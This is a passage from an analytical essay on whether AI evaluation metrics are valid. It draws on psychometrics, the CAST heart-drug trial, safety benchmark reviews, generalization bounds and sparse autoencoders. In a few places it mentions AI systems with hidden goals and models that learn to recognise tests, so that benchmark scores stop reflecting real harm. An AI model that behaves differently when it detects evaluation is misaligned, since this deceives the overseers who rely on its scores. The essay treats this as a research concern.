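These results are evidence against the views that a definition automatically improves prediction and that data beats judgment. They don't test Wentworth's main claim, because the students had no reason to raise their scores. The traits were also familiar. Most people have a fair idea of how a dominant or sociable person behaves, so it is easy to write good statements about those traits. Researchers know much less about how an AI system with a hidden goal would behave.

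### Correlations and causes

By 1955 Meehl had moved some way toward theory, in the paper on construct validity that he wrote with Cronbach. They imagine a test that predicts sweaty palms, and add further results to show that it measures anxiety. The test correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It might instead measure academic ambition, but then it should correlate with social class and career aims, and it doesn't.

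Campbell and Fiske turned this into a standard procedure in 1959. It looks for agreement between different ways of measuring the same construct, called convergent evidence, and a lack of agreement between measures of different constructs, called discriminant evidence. Revelle gives an example from a large online study in which some participants asked acquaintances to rate them. Participants' own conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.55 with acquaintances' ratings of their conscientiousness, and at no more than 0.28 with ratings of any other trait. For openness, the correlation between participants' own scores and acquaintances' ratings was only 0.30.

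Denny Borsboom and colleagues objected in 2004 that no pattern of correlations makes a test valid. A valid test, they argued, measures something that exists, and differences in that thing cause the differences in scores. Among children, for instance, shoe size predicts reading ability because both increase with age, but reading ability doesn't affect shoe size. The objection is hard to act on in psychology, where researchers can't simply make a person more anxious by a known amount. But AI researchers can train a hidden goal into a model, or weaken its recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the test score changes.

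Revelle thinks psychologists have given up too much predictive accuracy to get scales that each measure only one thing. He shows this with ten questions about everyday activities, five stereotypically feminine and five stereotypically masculine. The feminine set correlates at 0.56 with a person's gender, and the masculine set at 0.52. All ten correlate at 0.74, although a single common factor accounts for only 15% of the variance in the combined score. The ten-question scale is terrible by the usual standard for measuring one thing, but it is clearly the best predictor of the three. Someone who only wants to predict gender should use it, while someone who wants to know what the score means should probably report a separate score for each set.

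### Heart drugs

Cardiologists in the 1980s had a metric with both a plausible mechanism and good predictive validity. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) report in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that people who had a certain kind of irregular heartbeat after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that doctors often gave them drugs to suppress it. Since a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm could start with these beats, suppressing them seemed likely to save lives.

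The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to Veeva's trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and admitted only those who responded. So every patient in the comparison had a drug that worked, judged by the heartbeat measure. The investigators then gave about half of them a placebo instead.

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the final counts for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the early results especially surprising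 because these patients began at only moderate risk. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 and a third, moricizine, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

Irregular heartbeats were a surrogate endpoint, a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a valid surrogate requires. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Statisticians usually give his criteria as four conditions:

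- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the true outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The equation means that the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate. If that had been true in CAST, each group's death rate would have depended only on how many of its patients still had irregular beats:

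P(death | Z) = Σ P(death | s) × P(s | Z)

The sum runs over the values s of the surrogate. The drugs moved patients from the riskier value to the safer one, so the death rate should have fallen. It more than doubled, which means the drugs also affected survival in some other way.

Predictive validity was therefore not enough. Irregular beats predicted death in untreated patients, but not what would happen when doctors suppressed the beats with these drugs. Checking Prentice's conditions would have revealed the problem, but only after a trial that counted deaths. Even a surrogate that meets the conditions for one drug might fail for another with different side effects.

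The same problem can arise when developers train a model to do better on a safety benchmark. The training is the treatment, the benchmark score is the surrogate, and harm to users is the outcome. Training that also teaches the model to recognize tests could violate Prentice's fourth condition.

### Do AI safety benchmarks meet these standards?

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 (38%) grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. The review contrasts safety benchmarks with temperature scales, which have physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether users' exposure to harm also halves.

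The 38% figure does not measure how many benchmarks are valid, because citing a regulation is much weaker grounding than deriving a metric from a theorem, and the personality studies suggest that a benchmark without a framework might predict just as well. Other counts in the review are more worrying. About 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Just 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for how they do it. 81% test only for risks that researchers had already identified.

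Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of requests related to self-harm, which make up about 5 in 10,000 real queries. The product is 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 unrefused self-harm request per 90,000 queries. The paper seems to have swapped the query frequencies for violence and sexual content, since its results for those categories don't follow from its inputs. Either way, the higher of those two results is about 1 query in 100, roughly a thousand times the figure for self-harm, although the model refused more than 80% of requests in every category.

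Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 gave substandard replies at the same rate, 12.5%. After adjusting for the number of teenagers using each service, severity and other factors, the review estimates about 14 times as much potential harm from the OpenAI model. The harm estimate would be more useful to a health agency deciding which company to contact first, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want something closer to the rate of substandard replies. Both figures depend on an AI grader that exactly matched expert judgments on 77% of a sample of 30 replies.

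Measures outside safety benchmarks are also often weakly linked to real harm. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical principles from 257 papers. Most assess a model or its output, and only about a quarter assess how people interact with it. The papers say little about how the measures relate to harm, or about what score should make a developer change its plans.

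Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for discriminant evidence in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning, into a capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with it across many models. Many correlated strongly, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A developer could therefore present general capability gains as progress on safety, hence the title. The models they tested are long out of date, so the correlations may no longer hold, but researchers can repeat the check on any new benchmark.

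A benchmark with a high correlation may still measure the right thing. More knowledgeable models may really repeat fewer myths, and someone deciding whether to release one would want to know that. The score is less useful for deciding which safety research to fund, since it would probably have gone up without that research. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

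Some newer tests may not meet even Regnault's minimal requirement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examines evaluations of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often while another model simulates the user. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user, much as mercury thermometer readings varied with the glass. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

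Caban also surveyed 55 papers on such evaluations and found that 26 did not report a chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The correction matters because two raters who each pass 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, though, so the share across the field could be lower.

The paper then proposes a formula that multiplies the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. If these are 70%, 80% and 75%, the evaluation as a whole is at most 42% valid. Caban rightly calls this a heuristic rather than a theorem. Nobody has shown that validity multiplies this way, and Caban couldn't find a figure for the validity of the grading in any of the benchmarks examined. For now, the formula is mainly a reminder that errors accumulate, even though it looks principled.

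None of these studies followed models after release to see whether better scores came with less harm. A developer could run a trial similar to CAST by randomly assigning users to either its current model or a version trained to score higher on a safety benchmark, then counting harmful incidents in both groups. The groups would have to be enormous to detect very rare harms, but a company with millions of users could probably get an answer fairly quickly for more common ones, such as bad advice to people in distress.

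## Did theory predict which neural networks would generalize?

Generalization is much easier to check than harm to users. Researchers can train a small network, measure its error on new data, and find out the same day whether a metric predicted the result. They have done this with thousands of networks, comparing metrics derived from theorems with metrics that someone noticed were informative.

### What a generalization bound guarantees

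A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Most bounds have the form

error on new data ≤ error on training data + penalty

and hold with a stated probability, such as 99%, over the random choice of training examples. The penalty grows with some measure of the network's complexity and usually shrinks as the number of examples, m, increases. Researchers can calculate the right-hand side without any new data. The theorem assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data.

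The classical approach measures a network's complexity by counting its parameters (weights), because a more flexible network can fit more noise. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, cite such a penalty, proportional to dh/√m for a network with d layers of h units trained on m examples. They trained networks with 5 layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The penalty is then 5 × 1,024/√60,000, or about 21, before multiplying by the theorem's constants. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it allows any error rate. They would need about 26 million images to bring the penalty down to 1.

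A network's parameter count also doesn't depend on what the network has learned. A large network can fit real labels or memorize random ones with the same number of parameters, but it does well on new data only if it learned from real labels.

### Norms, sharpness and PAC-Bayes

Theorists therefore looked for measures that depend on the trained weights, such as norm-based measures, which use the size of the weights. In one family of bounds, the penalty is the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch its input) and the distance the weights moved during training, divided by √m and by the margin. The margin is how far the network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the next best answer. If no layer stretches its input much, small changes to an image can't change the answer much, so the network should be simple in a useful sense.

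Sharpness is how much a slight change to the weights raises the training error. It began as an empirical measure. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues noticed that networks trained on large batches of examples tended to reach sharper solutions and do worse on new data.

PAC-Bayes bounds give sharpness a theoretical role. They cover a random network, drawn from a distribution Q around the trained weights, rather than one fixed network. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) uses this simplified version:

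E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L̂] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

The left side is the average error on new data of networks drawn from Q, and E_Q[L̂] is their average error on the training data. P is a prior distribution over weights, which researchers must fix before they see the training data. The term KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P, so it raises the bound more when the network has learned more from the data. δ is the small probability that the bound fails.

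If P and Q are both bell curves with standard deviation σ, centered on the initial weights w₀ and the trained weights w, then KL = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²). A flat solution tolerates more noise, so researchers can choose a larger σ, which lowers the penalty. Suppose there are 50,000 examples, δ is 1%, and the noisy networks make errors on 10% of the training data. With a KL of 5,000, the penalty is 0.22 and the bound is 32%. A flatter solution that tolerated twice the noise would lower KL to 1,250 and the bound to 21%. With a KL of 100,000, the penalty alone is about 1, so the bound exceeds 100% and is vacuous.

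### A test on more than 10,000 networks

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 such measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, a type designed for images. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters, the settings that developers pick before training: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout (randomly switching off units), weight decay (shrinking the weights during training) and optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). For each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on photographs of house numbers.

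Training stopped when each network reached the same low loss on its training data. Otherwise a measure could have done well merely by detecting which networks had trained for longer.

Nearly all the bounds were vacuous, so the researchers scored only how well each measure ranked the networks. For each pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher complexity also had the larger generalization gap. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a reversed ranking. They also calculated Ψ, an average from comparisons between networks that differed in only one hyperparameter.

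This second score shows when a measure relies on a shortcut. A measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would get a respectable τ of 0.362, but a Ψ of only 0.11.

| Measure | τ, all pairs | Ψ, one change at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
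| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap with random noise added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral-norm bound ranked roughly 77% of pairs of networks backwards. For prediction alone, reversing its ranking would have given a higher τ than any sharpness measure in the table, although much of its predictive power came from tracking depth. Parameter counting also tended to rank networks backwards, since deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps. The path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output, was the most successful norm in the table.

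Sharpness predicted generalization best. The top measure is the largest disturbance, relative to the size of each weight, that a network can withstand in the worst direction before its training error reaches 10%. It is very close to what Keskar's group had proposed from experiments. Theory helped explain why sharpness might matter, but when Jiang and colleagues put the same quantity inside a complete bound, τ fell to −0.159 on average over five runs. With the extra terms the theorem requires, the bound ranked networks of different depths almost exactly backwards.

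The winner in the table also depended on when training stopped. When the researchers stopped earlier, at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the path norm beat that winner on both scores.

### Failures hidden by averages

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to averaging a theory's results across settings, because a good average can conceal settings where the theory always fails. The paper argues that a theory should predict the effect of a change in every setting it is meant to cover. It compares 24 measures in 1.6 million rankings of networks that differ in one respect, such as having four layers instead of three, and ignores pairs whose generalization gaps are too close to tell apart.

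Each of the 24 measures had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction. Most measures handled changes in the amount of training data well but had much more trouble with changes in depth. One PAC-Bayes measure worked when networks went from three layers to four and failed completely when they went from four to five.

This test is severe, because a measure fails if it does badly in just one of thousands of settings. That seems fair if the measure is supposed to explain generalization. But someone choosing between networks might be happy with a measure that worked in 90% of settings, and some measures came close to that on the house-number photographs alone.

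Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier, a simpler model that separates two classes with a flat boundary, to show how a valid bound can fail to explain error. One bound on the classifier's error depends on the length of its weight vector. Doubling that length after training raises the bound but does not change any predictions. Length can therefore correlate with error across trained classifiers without causing it. Similarly, irregular heartbeats predicted deaths in the heart-drug trial, but suppressing them did not save lives.

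### What no bound of this kind can do

Nagarajan and Kolter found a more basic problem, which is that some bounds grow as researchers add training data, when a useful bound should shrink. On MNIST, the test error of their networks fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, but two prominent norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error to about 37% of its earlier value and made the bounds almost five times as large. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting point when there was more data to fit, and this outweighed the division by √m. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches.

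Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the technique behind most of these bounds. A uniform-convergence bound has to cover every network in some set, including those that perform badly on the training data at hand. They constructed examples in which training always produces a classifier with tiny test error ε. Even if the set contains only classifiers that training could produce, the tightest such bound on the gap between training and test error is at least 1 − ε, which is nearly vacuous. This is because, for almost any training sample, the set includes a classifier that is excellent on new data but wrong on nearly all of that sample. The proof covers only the constructed problems and doesn't rule out uniform convergence working when developers add explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

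Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a broader limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. Suppose a network perfectly fits 1,000 labeled images. In one world, its answers on all other images are also correct. In another, the labels of those other images are decided by coin flips. The training data and the trained network are identical in both worlds, so any formula based only on them must give the same error estimate in both. If the true error is 0% in one world and 50% in the other, that estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

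Their theorem quantifies this for training sets that are small compared with what the networks could fit. In that case, any estimator is off by roughly 12.5 points or more for a large share of combinations of learning algorithm and data source. Even when a bound takes the learning algorithm into account, an algorithm that learns certain rich families of problems well can't also have a tight bound for all of them.

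The result allows a tight bound for photographs or English text, but it implies that such a bound needs an assumption about the data or the algorithm, and many published bounds don't state one. The theorem doesn't apply to a held-out test, because the test supplies new data. Gastpar and colleagues still want bounds, because a test result does little to explain why an algorithm generalizes or how to design a better one.

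### What has changed since 2025

Newer work has mostly strengthened the criticism of measures computed from trained weights. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) changed the training of one image network in ways that barely affected its test error. The path norm, which was the norm that had looked best in 2019, started at about 100,000 with one optimizer but was near 0.1 with another, and a smaller learning rate raised it above 100,000 again. Its trend with more data also changed.

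A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was more stable, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST digits as for CIFAR-10 photographs, which are much harder to classify. Stability alone proves little. Parameter counts passed the stability test easily because changing the learning rate doesn't change how many parameters a network has.

One bound, which Zhang and Louis call a calibration tool, did better. It uses the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels, so it depends on which function the network computes and not on the size of its weights. It ranked the datasets correctly and tracked how error fell with more data. But researchers calculate it with an approximation that leaves out the training process, so they can't use it to choose an optimizer or a learning rate.

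Researchers are still looking for a better weight-based measure. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) identifies a continuing need for a measure that works across architectures and datasets without validation data. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tests measures in pairs because a single measure may not be enough.

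### Bounds for language models

The bounds have improved a great deal, largely because theorists replaced parameter counts with compressed size. Few networks can be described in a small number of bits, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the training data by luck.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived such a bound for Pythia, a family of open language models. They measure loss in nats per token, where lower is better and random guessing among 50,000 possible tokens gives about 11. In their typical example, the training loss is about 2 and the bound adds four terms:

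- The cost of describing the model, about 1.22 nats. It depends on the ratio of parameters to training tokens, here 1 to 20, and on storing each parameter in 3 bits.
- The cost of smoothing, about 0.47. They mix the model's predictions with a little random guessing so that no single token can produce an enormous loss.
- The cost of rounding the parameters to so few bits, about 0.10.
- A term for how much the loss varies between tokens, about 0.03.

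The total is 1.8, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45. This guarantee is far better than choosing among 50,000, but much too loose to distinguish two similar models.

The rounding and variation terms shrink as models grow, which supports the paper's title, but the two largest terms do not shrink when the number of bits per parameter is fixed. Finzi and colleagues also give a different argument, based on how much information a model absorbs in training, in which the largest term shrinks too. This argument gives worse bounds at the sizes they tested, and they expect its estimate of a model's information to become the tighter one only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

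The guarantee also covers the rounded and smoothed model, not the one people would use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises the same objection to an earlier bound for the LLaMA 2 models, which holds only for versions stored at 2 bits per parameter.

A bound can be only slightly better than vacuous. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in it. For GPT-2 Small, an old model, the bound on loss is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and an actual loss of 7.37.

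The tightest recent results are for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives bounds within 6–11% of the measured accuracy of models with billions of parameters. Only the change from the original model has to be compressed, but with 10,000 training problems, keeping the penalty under 10 percentage points means describing everything the model learned from them in roughly 290 bits, about as much as 36 characters of plain text.

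They did this by training an ordinary model and then training a second model to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers. The penalty in the theorem depends only on the size of the final change, not on how much computing went into finding it. The second model kept 84–97% of the first one's performance.

Zhang and Louis suspect that compression bounds can be tight for the wrong reason. They examined an earlier bound for image networks and found that most of its value came from errors introduced by rounding the weights. Its complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data. The bound was close to the true value but didn't explain why the original network generalized.

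Zhu and colleagues also prove that the compression penalty disappears, leaving only ordinary sampling error, when the model is tested on labeled data that played no part in choosing it. With 1,000 fresh problems, a standard inequality gives a guarantee within 3.9 percentage points of the measured accuracy, at 95% confidence. This held-out guarantee applies to the uncompressed model and needs no special training, so for most purposes it is better than the compression-based one.

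### New kinds of data

All of these guarantees assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. This assumption often fails, for instance when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's scans.

Theorists who study this problem, called domain adaptation, usually bound the error on the new data by the sum of three quantities: the error on the old data, a distance between the two data sources, and the lowest combined error that any single network of the same type could achieve on both. The distance depends on how much the rate of disagreement between two networks can change from the old data to the new. Large networks are so flexible that some pair agrees on nearly all the old images and disagrees on nearly all the new ones, which pushes the distance toward its maximum. Calculating the lowest combined error requires labels for the new data, which people often lack.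 The distance is also the same for every network of that type, so it doesn't help compare them.

Empirical researchers found a much simpler pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on familiar test data against their accuracy on shifted data. For many kinds of shift, the points fell close to a straight line after a transformation that stretches values near 0% and 100%. Models usually did worse on the shifted data, but those that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data. Researchers could therefore use the line to predict a new model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data.

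Finding the line normally takes labels for the new data. A year later, Baek and colleagues showed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* how to find it without labels. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. When accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same line.

Suppose two networks agree on 90% of familiar images and 72% of new ones, and another two agree on 80% and 56%. If we leave out the transformation, the line through those points has a slope of 1.6. A network with 85% accuracy on familiar images should then get about 64% on the new ones. No theorem establishes that agreement and accuracy must fall on the same line, but the estimate is far more informative than the domain-adaptation bound.

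The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial image distortions and for tissue slides from different hospitals. Baek and colleagues observed that agreement usually stopped following a line when accuracy did, which gives users some warning. But lines can also be misleading. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) reports that models trained on uncurated text embeddings (numerical summaries of text) produced spurious predictions after they had collapsed. Models that give the same answer to everything agree perfectly on any data, so counting agreement wouldn't detect them.

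Language models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on new data, but this depends on the metric. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracked a model's perplexity during training. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. On familiar data, perplexity and a standard accuracy score correlated at −0.94, so lower perplexity went with better answers. On shifted data, the most accurate version of the model had some of the worst perplexity, because it had become more confident and perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

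Other methods estimate accuracy on unlabeled data from a model's own outputs. *ALSA* (2025) found that every existing method it compared missed the true accuracy by more than 10% on at least one dataset. Its own method's error stayed below 10%, but the paper acknowledges that no method can be right under all conditions. For example, a new hospital might label its scans by different rules, and no method could detect this from the unlabeled scans alone.

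### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory probably offers the strongest recent candidate for a principled measure. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Neural networks have this property, so classical formulas that penalize every parameter equally don't suit them.

The theory's main quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how quickly good solutions run out as someone demands a lower loss. Researchers usually work with a local version, because training finds one particular solution w* and not the best one overall. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the definition. Take the region around w* where the loss is within ε of its value at w*, and call its volume V(ε). As ε approaches zero,

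V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(k−1)

where c is a constant and k is a whole number that matters less than λ.

In a model with two parameters, x and y, if the loss is x² + y², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x² alone, y makes no difference, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Then λ = ½, the same as for a model with only the parameter x. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc 100-fold but the strip only 10-fold. In general, a model with d parameters that all matter has λ = d/2, and a model with redundant parameters has a smaller λ.

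A Bayesian learner weighs all possible settings of a network by how well they fit n examples. Watanabe proved that such a learner favors the solution with the lowest score, which is approximately n × loss + λ ln n, where λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10 and a complex one has λ = 50, but the complex one's loss is lower by 0.001. With 100,000 examples, the complex solution's loss term is 100 lower but its complexity term is 460 higher, so the learner favors the simple one. With a million examples, the loss term is 1,000 lower and the complexity term is 553 higher, so the learner switches to the complex one. This could explain why networks sometimes change abruptly.

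The coefficient λ also avoids a problem that Zhang and Louis found with norms. Rescaling the weights can change a norm enormously without changing the network's predictions, but λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates.

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual estimate:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss near w* − loss at w*)

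β controls how strongly the sampling favors low loss. Researchers move the weights randomly around w*, with a pull back toward it, and record the average rise in loss. Each direction in which the loss curves upward adds about ½ to the estimate, and each flat direction adds nothing, which matches the disc and the strip.

Researchers have mainly used these estimates to study training. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier work that used refined versions of the coefficient to track how attention heads in a language model specialize. Others apply the theory to grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. The training loss can fail to reveal such changes, so a measure that detects them could be useful even if it never predicted test error.

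The learning coefficient has weaker theoretical support than its definition suggests. Watanabe's theorem concerns Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce error. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that without known true values, it is hard to tell whether the sampling used to estimate the coefficient has run long enough, and that tuning the sampling can be resource-intensive. The paper's exact algorithm works for models with two parameters, far smaller than language models, which have billions.

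None of these papers shows that the coefficient predicts generalization better than sharpness does, or better than a quick check on a validation set. A fair test would add the coefficient to the measures compared in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, then put it through Zhang and Louis's stress tests. If it ranked networks correctly across optimizers where sharpness failed, that would be a success for principled measurement.

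### Which measures have people used to choose a model?

Developers choose between networks by testing them on held-out data. They also use empirical formulas to decide how large a model to train and on how much text, before anyone can prove why the formulas work. Finzi and colleagues tried to explain one of these formulas rather than replace it.

Sharpness has had more practical influence than the other theoretical measures, but it has influenced how developers train models rather than which models they choose. An algorithm called sharpness-aware minimization searches for weights whose neighbors also have low loss, and Zhang and Louis report that it typically improves accuracy. In ordinary statistics, a criterion called sBIC uses learning coefficients to choose between models with redundant parameters.

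PAC-Bayes bounds have come closest to supporting a safety decision in robotics. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) trained a robot's controller in 5,000 environments and guaranteed an average success rate of 80.3% at steering around obstacles, even if the new obstacles tended to be larger than those in training. An engineer could compare that guarantee with a required success rate, and approve the controller if the requirement were 75% but not if it were 90%. The guarantee was possible because the researchers could generate environments at will and specify how much new environments might differ from those in training.

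There is no comparable case for a large language model. The new bounds apply to altered versions of the models, and a developer can get a tighter guarantee for the actual model by testing it on 1,000 fresh problems. The bounds also don't help with requests unlike anything in the test set, where held-out tests are weakest, because they assume that new data comes from the same source as the training data. This field so far gives little support to Leo Gao's argument that theory should help most on unfamiliar systems. The most informative forecasts for unfamiliar data came from a straight-line trend that was not derived from theory and holds only for some kinds of change in the data.

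## Does better reconstruction mean a better explanation of a model?

Researchers can check a measure of generalization against a network's actual error on new data, but they can't check an explanation of a language model the same way, because nobody has a list of the concepts the model uses. For several years, developers of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) judged them mostly by how accurately they reproduced a model's internal activity. When researchers tried SAEs on practical tasks, the results were often much less impressive.

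### How a sparse autoencoder works

Every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token the model reads. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so people can't learn much by reading the numbers one at a time.

The superposition hypothesis is a popular explanation for this. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm if only a few features are active at once. An activation x is then a sum

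x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is a feature's direction and nearly all of the amounts a are zero.

An SAE tries to recover the directions and amounts from the activations alone, without labels:

1. The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁). ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
2. The decoder adds up the features' directions in those strengths to produce a reconstruction, x̂ = W₂z + b₂.
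3. Training adjusts both parts to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, over a very large number of activations.

The first term of this objective is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature strengths, and λ sets its weight. The decoder's directions have a fixed length, so training can't lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

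A small example shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0. Then an activation equal to 2f₁ also equals 3f₁ + f₂ + f₃. Both descriptions reconstruct it perfectly, but the strengths sum to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first.

After training, researchers write a short description of each feature based on the text that activates it. They usually have a language model do this, because an SAE can have tens of thousands of features or more.

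### What the standard scores measure

Researchers usually report two scores together. Sparsity, or L0, is the average number of features active at once, typically between 20 and 200. The other score measures how well the reconstruction can replace the original. A common choice is "loss recovered", which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's ordinary loss when predicting the next token, H* is its loss when researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when they set the activation to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.3 and 10, the SAE recovers 6.7/7, or about 96%, of the loss that zeroing adds.

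Researchers compared new designs on this trade-off. For example, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues presented their design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* as a Pareto improvement, meaning it did better on one score without doing worse on the other.

It is hard to know what to do about the 0.3 increase in loss. It means the model typically gives the correct token about a quarter less probability than before, since e^−0.3 is 0.74. But 0.3 is an average. The loss might rise a little on every token, or it might rise by 10 on 3% of tokens and not at all on the rest. If the model's computation on those 3% determined whether it would lie, the SAE would be useless for catching lies. The percentage recovered also depends on how much the loss rises when researchers set the activation to zero. If it rose only to 5, the same SAE would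 recover 85%.

### How far the theory goes

These scores are principled in a limited sense. If the superposition hypothesis is correct, the true decomposition is sparse and reconstructs activations very well, so it is reasonable to train for both. But the hypothesis doesn't imply that an SAE's features must be the right ones once its error falls below some level. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 and still provide no insight. It could have a separate feature for each activation.

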